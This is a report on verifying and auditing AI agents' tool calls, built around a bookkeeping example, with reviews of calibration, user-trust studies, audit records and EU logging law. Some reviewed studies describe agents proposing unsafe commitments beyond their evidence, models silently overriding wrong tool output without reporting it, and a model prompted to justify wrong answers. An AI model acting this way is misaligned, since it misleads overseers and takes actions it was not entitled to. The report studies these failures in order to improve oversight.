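| Unknown | The ledger copy may be out of date | Wait and read again |
| Verifier error | The verifier can't log in to the ledger | Repair the verifier |
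| Fail | The entry shows 12,500 euros | Correct the entry |

If one red label covered all four, the bookkeeper might correct an entry that was right or enter an invoice that was already there.

Some schemes distinguish these states. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) classifies agents' checks of their own work. If the agent ran no check, the outcome stays empty. Otherwise, it is an exposed error, support for a pass, or no effective result. One clear error outweighs any number of passes. The IETF's *verification family* (2026), another draft, has separate values for claims that nobody has probed, claims that nobody can verify, errors, and refuted claims.

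Merging the states can also distort statistics. Sediqin and colleagues looked for answers that Gemini 3.6 Flash had produced without any traceable work. Among 97 tasks, they found 25 such cases and 44 clean ones, and reached no verdict on the other 28. The rate of such cases is 36.2% if the 28 are left out, 25.8% if they all count as clean, and 54.6% if they all count as answers without traceable work. Since tasks without a verdict probably differ from the rest, the range from 25.8% to 54.6% represents the result better than any single figure.

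A system can record the states separately and still treat some of them the same way. Sediqin and colleagues' gate marks a pass that nobody can regrade as unverified and doesn't count it as trusted. Leaving such passes out of the total would raise the trusted share on Agents' Last Exam only from 22.6% to 25.7%. Withholding trust is the safer default for payments, as long as the record shows why it was withheld.

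Programs can easily treat "unknown" as a pass by accident. According to the NabaOS documentation, a rule that stops a task when an amount exceeds 1,000 also stops it when the amount is missing. But the program skips a step that should run only when an amount exceeds 1,000 if it can't read the amount as a number. If that step asked the bookkeeper for approval, the bookkeeper would not be asked.

An empty value can be correct. Nimble gives an empty cell a high grade if the cited sources show that the data doesn't exist, as when a product has no public price.

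Parts of a single claim can also have different states. The IETF's *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) requires three separate results for an action: whether a named person authorised it beforehand, what another machine reported afterwards, and whether the intended physical effect occurred. A similar division would suit the invoice, since the bookkeeper may have authorised the booking and the service may have reported success while the state of the ledger is still unknown.

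### NabaOS's calibration table

Trust levels are *calibrated* if the share of correct results at each level matches the reliability stated for that level. Basu reports the share of correct claims at each of NabaOS's five levels and describes the levels as well calibrated.

| Level | Claims that were correct | Promises that would fit the stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Verified | 98.7% | 97.4% or 100% |
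| Mostly Verified | 94.2% | 91.1% or 97.3% |
| Partial | 82.5% | 76.7% or 88.3% |
| Unreliable | 23.4% | No error stated |
| Ungrounded | 71.2% | No error stated |

The table shows that the labels distinguish better claims from worse ones. But the paper never states a probability for any level, so the results can't be compared with one. Basu gives only calibration errors, of 1.3, 3.1 and 5.8 points for the top three levels, and doesn't explain where they come from. The missing probabilities can't be worked out from these errors, because each error fits two values, one below the result and one above it.

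The paper also gives no rule for assigning the levels. It explains how NabaOS compares a claim with its receipt, but not what makes a claim "Mostly Verified" rather than "Partial". Three annotators marked the level each test response should receive, so they must have had some rule. Basu doesn't report how often NabaOS's levels matched theirs. Without the rule, another developer can't reproduce the table.

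Claims labeled "Ungrounded" were right three times as often as those labeled "Unreliable", although Basu gives claims without evidence the lowest confidence. Unreliable claims presumably conflict with the evidence, while ungrounded claims have no evidence for or against them. "Suppliers rarely mind a short delay" may well be true even though no tool result supports it. The ungrounded group probably also includes well-supported claims, because NabaOS labels a whole response ungrounded if the model fails to tag it. "Not checked" should therefore be a separate label, outside the ordered scale.

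Basu's explanations don't always fit the test. The table describes ungrounded claims as opinions without a true answer, yet counts 71.2% of them as correct. Basu attributes most of the errors among fully verified claims to tools that returned wrong data. But all six kinds of planted error change the agent's response, and the paper doesn't describe any in the tools' data.

It is also unclear whether the figures describe claims or responses, since the table's caption refers to claims and the text refers to responses. If a response contained five independent claims, each 98.7% likely to be right, all five would be right only 93.7% of the time.

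The percentages would also change in normal use, where errors are rarer than in Basu's test. At NabaOS's headline rates, about 2% of flagged responses in the test would be correct. If only 5% of responses contained an error, nearly half of those flagged would be correct. Neither the 23.4% for "Unreliable" claims nor the 98.7% for "Fully Verified" claims can therefore serve as a general estimate.

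### What a sound calibration test would need

Before the test, the developer should publish the rule for each trust level and the reliability they promise for it, such as "at least 99% of claims at this level are right". Otherwise, they could choose promises that fit the results.

The test should use outputs from real work, with errors at their usual rate. A developer may need to oversample rare labels to get enough cases, but should then weight the results to restore the normal proportions. Bookkeeping and web research need separate tests because their tools have different error rates.

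The tester also has to establish the right answer without relying on the verifier's evidence. For example, to check a receipt's claim that the tool recorded 1,250 euros, the tester should look at the ledger and the original invoice, preferably without seeing the label.

Verifying a high trust level takes many claims. Two errors in 150 claims give 98.7% correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 95.3% to 99.6%. Twenty errors in 1,500 claims give the same percentage, but the interval narrows to 98.0% to 99.1%. A tester needs about 300 independent claims with no errors to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of claims at a level are correct. Claims from the same response are not independent, because one bad tool result can make several of them wrong, so the number needed in practice is higher. Basu does not report the number of claims at each level or any confidence intervals.

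The results should include how often each level occurs, because a system could make "Fully Verified" extremely reliable by using it for 1% of claims and calling the rest "Partial".

Finally, the developer has to repeat the test when the model, the tools or the verifier changes. Even without a change, one round may not be enough. In one round, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's result changed between runs on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In another round, which used 50 of the same tasks, it changed on 46.0%.

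### From a level to an action

A trust level helps only if it changes what the runtime or the user does. Basu's NabaOS lets the developer set a threshold for each level and choose whether the runtime blocks the response, adds a warning or passes it. A trading agent could use a "paranoid" mode, which blocks any response that contradicts a receipt, while a general assistant could deliver the same response with a warning.

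Other systems add a fourth option, asking a person. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a different system from Red Hat's, uses allow, warn, block and review. The runtime proceeds after a warning, but a review requires a decision by a person or a second set of rules. The NabaOS documentation describes a similar option, "confirm", which blocks the action if nobody is available to answer. Nimble advises users that they can act on high grades, should spot-check medium ones, and should treat low ones as leads.

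It should also be possible to inspect how a trust level leads to an action. The *verification family* draft requires a published document that specifies how results become recommendations and how recommendations become a decision to act or halt. Each version has its own identifier and can't change after publication, so an operator who later relaxes the rules has to publish a new version.

Blocking a report doesn't undo the tool call it describes. If the runtime blocks an unreliable report about invoice 4471 without explaining why, the bookkeeper may assume the booking failed and enter the invoice by hand, although it is already in the ledger. For calls that change something, the runtime should at least show the user that the outcome is uncertain.

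The cost of an error determines how reliable a result must be before the runtime accepts it without review. Let p be the share of results at a level that are right, C the cost of acting on a wrong result, and R the cost of a review. If the reviewer finds every error, accepting without review is cheaper when

(1 − p)·C < R, or p > 1 − R/C.

Suppose the bookkeeper needs two euros' worth of time for each review.

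| Result | Cost of an error | Accept without review above |
|---|---|---|
| A draft note for the bookkeeper | 20 euros | 90% |
| A ledger entry that someone can correct later | 100 euros | 98% |
| A payment that nobody can recover | 1,250 euros | 99.84% |

If a tool is right 90% of the time and a check catches 60% of its errors, a result that passes the check is right 95.7% of the time. That is enough for the draft note but not for the ledger entry. If the check catches 95% of errors, a result that passes is right 99.4% of the time, which is enough for both but not for the payment. The same trust level can therefore justify different actions depending on how the result will be used, and a policy that treated every "verified" result the same way would be too strict for notes or too lenient for payments.

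The formula overstates the value of review if the reviewer misses errors. Metere warns that people who must approve every irreversible action start approving everything automatically. If the bookkeeper caught only half of the errors, reviewing ledger entries would be worthwhile only at trust levels below 96%. The threshold for the payment would still be 99.68%, so the company would do better to add a stronger check, such as comparing the account number with an older invoice, than to rely on the bookkeeper's approval.

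## What users make of trust labels

Even if 99% of the claims labelled "verified" are right, the label may not help the bookkeeper. Whether it does depends on three questions:

- **Comprehension:** does the bookkeeper know what the verifier checked?
- **Reliance:** does the bookkeeper accept more of the right entries and fewer of the wrong ones?
- **Decisions:** are the books more accurate, or does the work take less time, than without the label?

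Understanding a trust label doesn't guarantee that a user will act on it. A bookkeeper may know that "verified" doesn't cover the currency but have no time to check the currency. Good decisions don't show that users relied on the label either, because a bookkeeper who accepts everything will still make mostly good decisions if the tool is nearly always right.

### No direct test so far

No published study seems to examine how users respond to graded verification labels on agents' tool results. Basu calls NabaOS's five trust levels "actionable" and argues that users can apply their own judgement to them, for example by giving a measured blood pressure more weight than the agent's conclusion about heart risk. But Basu reports no test with users, and warns that the labels can create a false sense of security, since a claim can be labelled "Fully Verified" for matching the tool's receipt even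 if the tool returned false data. Finding out whether users know this would take a comprehension test.

There is also little research on simpler systems. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), few studies have directly examined how consumers doubt, check and rely on false output from such advisers in real settings. All the evidence below is indirect because it comes from studies of other labels, other kinds of AI output or older machines.

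### A second opinion from a model

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, and another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to each answer. The third group saw an explanation from a second model, which the instructions described as "a different AI" that would check the answer.

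| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Second model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the first two if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people who saw the second model's explanation caught significantly fewer errors. They were about as confident in their judgements as the other groups, so they probably didn't realise how many errors they were missing.

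The best kind of support depends on how common errors are. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have judged 92% correctly, compared with 89% for the full article and 84% for the paragraphs. A label can therefore make a bookkeeper more accurate overall even if the bookkeeper still accepts most of the wrong entries.

The second model was a poor verifier because it was prompted to justify every answer, even wrong ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. The experiment shows that people follow a misleading verdict, but an accurate verifier might have helped them. The harm was also limited to answers that were lists or summaries. The type of support made no clear difference to accuracy for short answers, such as where a study took place, which are more like an invoice number.

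More detailed information about reliability doesn't necessarily help either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on individual words. Accuracy was 62–66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

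Highlighting words raised people's agreement with the model by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, from 82.7% to 88.6% for right answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong ones. A useful display would have widened the gap between the two rates.

Showing a score for each reasoning step made people check outside sources less often. They clicked on the sources in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without any scores, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Another passage in the paper implies a much lower click rate for this group, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display may have let people judge reliability without outside sources, but it didn't make their answers more accurate.

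The scores came from the model itself, and models are often overconfident, so the displays may have contained little useful information. A verdict based on reading the ledger could be more helpful. The three displays also used different methods to estimate and draw the uncertainty, so they differed in more than their level of detail.

### An automatic verdict among other tools

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) studied people who could choose when to consult an automatic check. They gave 22 participants an article about the film industry, a table of 1,724 films and a browser extension with four tools: an AI chat, a searchable table, a chart builder and Auto Check, which writes and runs code to test a claim, then displays a verdict with an explanation. Of the article's six planted claims, three were true, two were misleading and one could not be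 settled from the data.

The researchers could compare their own verdicts with those of Auto Check and the participants in 79 cases.

| Researchers' verdict | Auto Check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 56 of 79 (71%) | 60 of 79 (76%) |

Participants got only four more verdicts right than Auto Check, and calling every claim "verified" would have been right 57% of the time. Because every participant could use Auto Check, the study can't show whether the tool improved their decisions. They may have missed misleading claims because they followed its verdicts, or because the claims were hard for both them and the tool to judge.

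Most of the mistakes concerned the article's claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. The article based this on dramas having the highest average rating in the table. A program can confirm that average, but a reader who sees "verified" may think the conclusion was confirmed too.

In 55 cases, participants built a chart after Auto Check had finished, often to test its conclusion. One person stopped using Auto Check for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict. But participants who found charts too demanding had to rely on AI tools they trusted less. Most of the group had a lot of experience with data and AI, so this problem could be more common among bookkeepers who can't easily query the ledger themselves.

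### Materials checked by a known tutor

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, examined a label backed by human review. In a university economics course, students received AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides for one half of the syllabus. A tutor checked and corrected the materials, which then carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified". They compared exam marks for both halves with those of the previous year's students, 170 people in total.

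Marks for the half with the new materials were 2.34 points out of 50 higher than expected from the trend in the other half, but they rose by only 0.73 points, which wasn't significant. The rest of the difference came from a 1.61-point fall in the other half, perhaps because students moved their revision time to the topics with new materials. The result for weaker students was more robust. Relative to the same trend, the share of marks below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points, and a clear fall remained when the researchers removed the lowest marks from the earlier year.

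Even if the materials caused this improvement, the label may have contributed nothing. No group received the same materials without the label or without the tutor's corrections, and extra study guides can help weaker students no matter who wrote them.

Dang and Nguyen also gathered comments from 36 students and concluded that the label encouraged them to use the materials but didn't stop them from scrutinizing the content. One student said, "The verification made me more critical, not less." But another had been listening for mistakes and relaxed after learning that a tutor had checked the materials, and a third could concentrate on understanding the content instead of checking facts. Relying on the label in this way was reasonable when a tutor had checked everything, but it would be risky if the checks had become superficial. The study didn't test whether students would notice a planted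 error.

The students' trust also depended on knowing the graduate teaching assistant (GTA) who had checked the materials. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." A label from an automatic verifier or a stranger might not have the same effect.

### Ratings of usefulness and trust

Many user studies measure only whether people like a system. Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) showed 250 people a video about Aletheia, a browser extension that classifies news claims as real or fake and explains its verdicts. Participants rated its checking function 4.0 out of 5 and the extension 83.4 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. The paper acknowledges that the usability score doesn't measure how well the system identifies fake news. The ratings also can't show whether participants would get better at identifying fake news themselves.

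Trust ratings alone also can't show whether users trust a system too much. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for literature reviews rated their trust in its unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5. Whether that is too high depends on how often the summaries are wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* warns that satisfaction and stated confidence are poor substitutes for measuring whether people rely on the right answers. The equal confidence of Irons and colleagues' three groups illustrates this problem.

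### Older experiments on alarms and labels

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events when the aid didn't prompt them, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. A bookkeeper might likewise miss a wrong supplier because no warning appeared, or enter invoice 4471 twice because of a mistaken "fail", even though the ledger shows the first entry.

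People become more complacent as an aid appears more reliable, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Dang and Nguyen cite. A verifier that misses fewer errors may therefore make users less likely to notice the errors it still misses.

Research on graded alarms gives some support for having more than two trust levels. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal. An automatic monitor used colours or spoken messages to indicate how likely a signal was. These alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks, and didn't necessarily add to their mental load. A busy bookkeeper could similarly use trust levels to decide which entries to look at first. But the alarms graded only likelihood, whereas a trust level may combine several properties.

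Labels can also change how people see unlabelled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand attached warnings to some false headlines, and people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they did when there were no warnings. In a second experiment, which asked what people would share, labelling some true headlines as verified removed the effect, because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. If a runtime marks only failed entries, the bookkeeper may assume that every other entry passed, including those no verifier examined. This is another reason for a separate "not checked" label.

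Users can also misunderstand a label for years. The padlock in a web browser meant that the connection to a site was encrypted, but many people took it as a sign that the site was honest. Fraudulent sites can encrypt their connections too. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants understood exactly what the icon meant. Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* in 2023 that it would replace the padlock in Chrome. Users could misread NabaOS's "Fully Verified" label in a similar way.

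### Three wordings of one verdict

Suppose a verifier reads the ledger and finds an entry for invoice 4471 with the amount 1,250. It doesn't check the currency, the supplier or anything else. A developer could describe this verdict in three ways.

| Wording | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|
| "Verified" | The whole entry is right, or someone has approved the invoice |
| "Record found with matching number and amount" | The amount is in euros, and it matches the supplier's original invoice |
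| "Record found with matching number and amount; currency not checked" | The verifier checked everything else, including the supplier |

"Verified" is the easiest label to read and the most like the padlock. The second wording includes the verifier's finding, but not whether the verifier compared the entry with the original invoice or only with the arguments of the agent's call.

The second wording might work somewhat like the paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' experiment, which helped people catch errors without recommending a verdict. But those participants could read the evidence for themselves, whereas the second wording only describes it. A link to the ledger entry would reduce that difference.

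Some evidence supports naming a gap, as the third wording does. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research across three domains in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people check for errors and rely on it appropriately. Small differences in phrasing may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

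However, mentioning the currency could suggest that the supplier was checked, much as warnings on some headlines made the headlines without warnings seem true. The bookkeeper may also stop reading the phrase if it appears on every entry.

In the closest test of wording alone, *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) used models as readers, kept a false answer the same, and changed only how a program worded the tool's output. The models accepted the false answer in all 90 trials when the wording was misleading about scope, completeness or uncertainty, and in none when it was clear. Clearer wording about the information's source made much less difference, reducing acceptances from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

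The question readers were asked also mattered. In a further test with 46 false answers, models given the missing facts still accepted 61% of the answers when asked whether they were *supported*, but none when asked whether they were *correct*. Without the missing facts, they accepted almost all the answers for either question. People may react differently, but the design would suit a study of bookkeepers.

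### An experiment to choose between them

A researcher could randomly assign bookkeepers to one of the three wordings or to no label, and show them all the same entries. The verifier would give every entry the same verdict, because the invoice number and amount would always match. Most entries would be right, but a few would have the wrong currency or supplier. Participants could open the ledger and the original invoice, and the software would record when they did. At the end, the researcher would ask them which fields the verifier had checked, to measure comprehension separately from reliance.

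The possible problems would lead to different results:

- If "Verified" is misleading, that group will accept more dollar entries than the group without a label.
- If naming the currency helps, the third group will accept fewer dollar entries than the second, without rejecting more of the right ones.
- If naming one gap hides the others, the third group will accept more entries with the wrong supplier than the second.

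The third wording could be best for currencies and worst for suppliers. In that case, the developer could list every important field the verifier didn't check, or extend the post-condition to cover the currency, which takes only one more comparison.

Such an experiment would need nearly 100 bookkeepers in each group, each seeing one dollar entry, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of dollar entries accepted. Showing each person many wrong entries would reduce that number but make people more suspicious than they are at work.

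To find out whether decisions improve, the researcher would also have to weigh the time bookkeepers spent on extra checks against the cost of the errors they caught.

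## What auditors need beside the label

In October, the bookkeeper can use the label "verified" beside invoice 4471 to decide whether to look at the entry. The accountant who audits the company's books the following March has to find out whether the label was justified, and needs more than the label to do that. An auditor must be able to repeat the check, or to contest it by showing that it tested the wrong condition, read the wrong data or didn't apply to this call.

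### The record of one check

A runtime can make this possible by storing a short record each time a verifier runs. In this one, the verifier missed an error.

| Field | Entry for the invoice | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Call | `record_invoice(4471, 1250)`, sent 7 October 2026, 10:14:02 | Compare the arguments with the supplier's invoice |
| Response | "Invoice 4471 recorded", no error | Compare the tool's answer with the ledger |
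| Post-condition | Version 3: exactly one entry for 4471, with amount 1,250 and status RECORDED | Judge whether the condition was strict enough |
| Applicability | Applies, because the call should create an entry; doesn't cover currency or supplier | Tell a real pass from a check that had nothing to test |
| Evidence | Main ledger database, read at 10:14:07: one row (4471, 1,250.00, USD, S-208, RECORDED) | Run the condition again on the same data |
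| Verdict | Pass; the check ran to the end | Compare it with the repeated check |
| Human correction | 12 March 2027, auditor: fail, the invoice is in euros | See who disagreed and why |

If the accountant runs version 3 on the stored row, the verdict is "pass" again, so the verifier worked as written. The mistake is in the condition, which doesn't test the currency. The accountant can see this only because the runtime saved the whole row, not just the three fields the verifier tested. The developer can write a version 4 that tests the currency and run it on all the rows saved since October to find other invoices the agent booked in dollars.

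The time and source of the reading matter because a colleague may have corrected the ledger entry by March, and a fresh reading wouldn't show the data the verifier checked. Without the condition's version number, the accountant might apply March's stricter condition to October's evidence and conclude that the verifier had malfunctioned. If a model gave the verdict, the record should also include the model's version and prompt, though rerunning the model may still give a different verdict.

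The correction should be recorded beside the original verdict, because if the accountant overwrote "pass" with "fail", the developer could no longer count the verifier's misses. The runtime can sign the record as it signs a receipt, which protects it from later changes but doesn't strengthen a weak post-condition.

### When the label and the trace diverge

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tests how well automatic labels describe what an agent did. Eight models worked on school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value in about 15% of calls, in up to 1,000 runs per model. Programs called *detectors* then labelled each run. One tested whether the final answer was right, another whether the agent had verified the calculator's results, and a third whether a wrong value had spread into later steps. The verification detector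 counted any repeat of an earlier calculation as a check.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 asked a calculator for 2 × 3 and received 5. It used 6 anyway, without repeating the call or mentioning the error, and its final answer was right. The detectors recorded that the wrong value hadn't spread and that the agent hadn't verified anything. Both labels followed the rules, but someone who read only "not verified" would think the agent had trusted the calculator.

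Adeniji and colleagues call this a *silent override*. Among the faults whose outcome the detector could determine, silent overrides made up 57% for Opus 4.8, 10% for nemotron-3-ultra and 85% for Mistral Large 3. These shares are approximate because the program that checks for admitted errors relies on keywords and has no access to reasoning that the model doesn't return.

The detector also applied the verification label to some runs that contained no verification. A human reviewer agreed with the label in 67 of 81 runs, but most of the 81 contained no verification, so a detector that always output "no" would have agreed with the reviewer more often. The κ score, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector had counted a repeated call as a check, for instance when the agent was stuck in a loop.

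Better detectors might not solve this, because part of the problem seems to be that people don't share a clear idea of what counts as verifying. Two annotators who saw no labels agreed with each other about verification in only 30 of 40 runs, again with a κ of 0.29. A record should therefore include the rule used to assign the label.

A label can depend as much on the detector's version as on the agent's behaviour. In a pilot test, the detector for spreading errors could not determine the outcome of 56 of nemotron-3-ultra's 155 faults. An improved version left only 6 of the same 155 undetermined.

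Auditors can also misread results when some runs stop early. nemotron-3-ultra was right in 83.1% of all runs and in 95.3% of those that produced an answer. Many of the runs without an answer had hit a step limit. In a second experiment, on chemistry questions, the server returned many of gpt-oss-20b's tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. Without planted faults, the model's accuracy was 52% if the affected runs counted as wrong and 97% if they were left out.

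The chemistry questions required energies that the agents could only look up. They used a wrong energy in 681 of 702 decidable cases and repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. Three models had repeated 41–70% of the calculator's faulty calculations in the arithmetic task, but no model repeated any in the chemistry task. A ledger is more like the chemistry database than the calculator, so the fact that an agent checks its arithmetic doesn't imply that it will check an invoice.

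Adeniji and colleagues propose that auditors should see, beside every automatic label, its evidence, whether the detector's check applied, whether something cut the run short, any known risks of error, and any human correction. Their software displays all of this. The detectors they audited were simple rules from that software, so the error rates don't carry over to other systems, but auditors of any system need the same information to find such errors.

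### A right label and an unjustified action

A label can be correct even though the evidence didn't justify acting on it. Suppose the agent guesses that an undocumented status code in the ledger, 2, means "approved for payment". The guess may be right, but it isn't enough evidence to justify sending 1,250 euros.

Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, met this problem in two collections of brain-imaging data. One column contained diagnosis codes, but no document recorded whether 0 or 1 stood for schizophrenia. Their system keeps the guess apart from the permission to use it:

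1. Ordinary code extracts facts from the files.
2. A model arranges the facts on an *Evidence Card*, which marks each one as observed, documented or inferred and lists what is still unresolved.
3. The agent proposes a label and an action, such as accepting the label or passing the case to a person.
4. A program allows the action only if the card contains the required evidence.

The researchers tested two models on 230 decisions. In each, the agent was supposed to check a proposal from an earlier stage, and the researchers either hid that proposal or showed it. "Unsafe" below means that the agent proposed to commit to something the evidence didn't permit. The figures describe the agents' own proposals, before the program in step 4 could stop them.

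| | Gemma4, hidden | Gemma4, shown | Qwen3, hidden | Qwen3, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 85.7% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| Right action | 40.9% | 83.0% | 26.5% | 37.4% |
| Unsafe | 37.8% | 19.1% | 20.0% | 35.2% |

Gemma4's share of right actions doubled, but an auditor who tracked only its labels would have seen almost no difference. More of Qwen3's labels were right, but its unsafe proposals also became more common.

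Some of Gemma4's improvement comes from the test's design, because an agent can't correct a proposal it never sees. The answers counted as right came from the researchers' own rules, so matching those answers shows consistency with the rules but doesn't establish that the answers are true. Every version used Evidence Cards, so the experiment can't show whether the cards helped.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues required the agents to state whether the proposal matched their own label. All 230 replies from each model were valid JSON, but the statement was missing from 23 of Gemma4's replies and 77 of Qwen3's. The system sent those cases to a person instead of treating a missing statement as "no". An empty applicability field in the invoice record needs to be handled the same way.

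Requiring evidence also has a drawback. In one of the collections, the program blocked Gemma4's reading of the diagnosis codes as unresolved, which made all 157 rows unusable, even though the reading agreed with the coding already in use on every row.

### Tracing a conclusion back to the data

An agent's conclusion may depend on several calls, and then the auditor needs to know how they fit together. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, describe an agent for data analysis that builds a graph of its evidence as it works. Suppose it reports that the company can pay its five open invoices this week:

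1. The agent's code reads the five amounts and adds them up. The runtime automatically links the total, 3,000, to those amounts and to the ledger file.
2. The agent *binds* the total to a sentence, "The open invoices come to 3,000 euros". It can bind a sentence only to a value that exists in the program.
3. It *infers* from this sentence and a similar one about the bank balance that the company can pay, and it records both premises and its reasoning.
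4. When it submits the answer, the system keeps only the parts of the graph that lead to it.

An auditor who doubts the conclusion can follow the links backwards and find the step that fails. However, binding proves only that the value exists. The agent could have bound 3,000 to a sentence about dollars. Jin and colleagues say that the mechanism enforces provenance but not truth. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that information can influence a decision without supporting it. If a false note in an agent's memory causes a payment, a complete trace would show this, but the note would still not justify the payment.

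Jin and colleagues measured how well answers could be traced by having a model split each answer into separate claims and look for support in the evidence the agent had exposed. VeriGraph's trained model had support for 87.6% of its claims. The paper reports the trained model's lead over the strongest ordinary agent as 14 points, but that agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, was strongest only in task scores. GPT-5.4 had the best support among the ordinary agents, at 78.5%, so the lead on this measure is about 9 points.

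Traceable answers can also be of little use. When Jin and colleagues left out one stage of training, support rose to 95.0%, but the overall task score fell from 73.7 to 37.8.

The pruning in step 4 makes the graph smaller and easier to read, but an auditor may need what it removes. Suppose a second query had returned a total of 3,400 euros and the agent had ignored it. The pruned graph would omit that query because it didn't lead to the answer, so the auditor would have to find it in the full log of calls.

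### Fifteen students and ten maths problems

There is little evidence on how well people audit such material. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that cuts a model's written reasoning into small linked segments, sends each to a program, a model or a person, and combines their votes. In the paper's experiment, 15 doctoral students in computer science audited two models' solutions to ten school maths problems. The students working with the system's automated auditors achieved an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a centralised audit by humans alone and 0.30 to 0.50 for single models.

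The mixed team's stated confidence was also more accurate. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.074, against 0.34 for the humans alone.

These results are weak evidence about tool calls. The students were checking reasoning, and they could test each step by redoing the arithmetic. Nobody can tell from an agent's reasoning whether invoice 4471 is in the ledger. The experiment also didn't compare an audit of labels alone with an audit of labels and evidence, a comparison a developer would need before building a record like the one above.

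Even for maths, the cause of the improvement is unclear, because the human audit lacked both the automated auditors and TRUST's method of splitting up the reasoning. Three versions that split it at random or into fixed lengths scored only 0.40. This suggests the splitting method matters, but those versions ran on GPT-OSS-20B, and it is unclear from the paper whether students took part in them. The sample of ten problems is also very small. On a larger set of 200 reasoning samples, TRUST was right in 72.4% of cases, compared with 68.7% for the best group of models voting together.

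### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some AI systems to keep logs, though not records as detailed as this one. Under the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help with three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
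- the monitoring that follows once the system is on the market
- monitoring of the system's operation by the organisation that uses it

The article mentions neither post-conditions nor verdicts. It sets minimum log contents only for one group of biometric systems. Their logs must contain the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The identity requirement is the closest to the human correction in the invoice record.

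The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* entered into force on 27 July 2026, set these dates:

| System | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
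| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for public authorities and already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An agent that books supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, so the bookkeeper's company would have to decide for itself whether to keep check records. Article 26(6) of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. If the company adopted that minimum, it could delete a record from 7 October on 7 April, after an audit in March but before one in May.

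How much the logs must contain is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough when people and AI share the work. It proposes that logs also record who had authority at each point, when a person exercised oversight, how mistakes were repaired and who owned the final decision. No court or regulator has to follow this reading of the law, but the accountant would want the same information about a disputed payment.

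### Storage and personal data

The invoice record takes up about a kilobyte, so a million would take up about a gigabyte. Evidence from web searches is much larger. If each check saved a 200-kilobyte page, a million checks would need 200 gigabytes. The runtime could instead store only the relevant passage and a hash of the whole page. But if the page later changed or disappeared, an auditor who wanted to see all of it would have to find a copy elsewhere, and could use the hash only to confirm that the copy matched the original.

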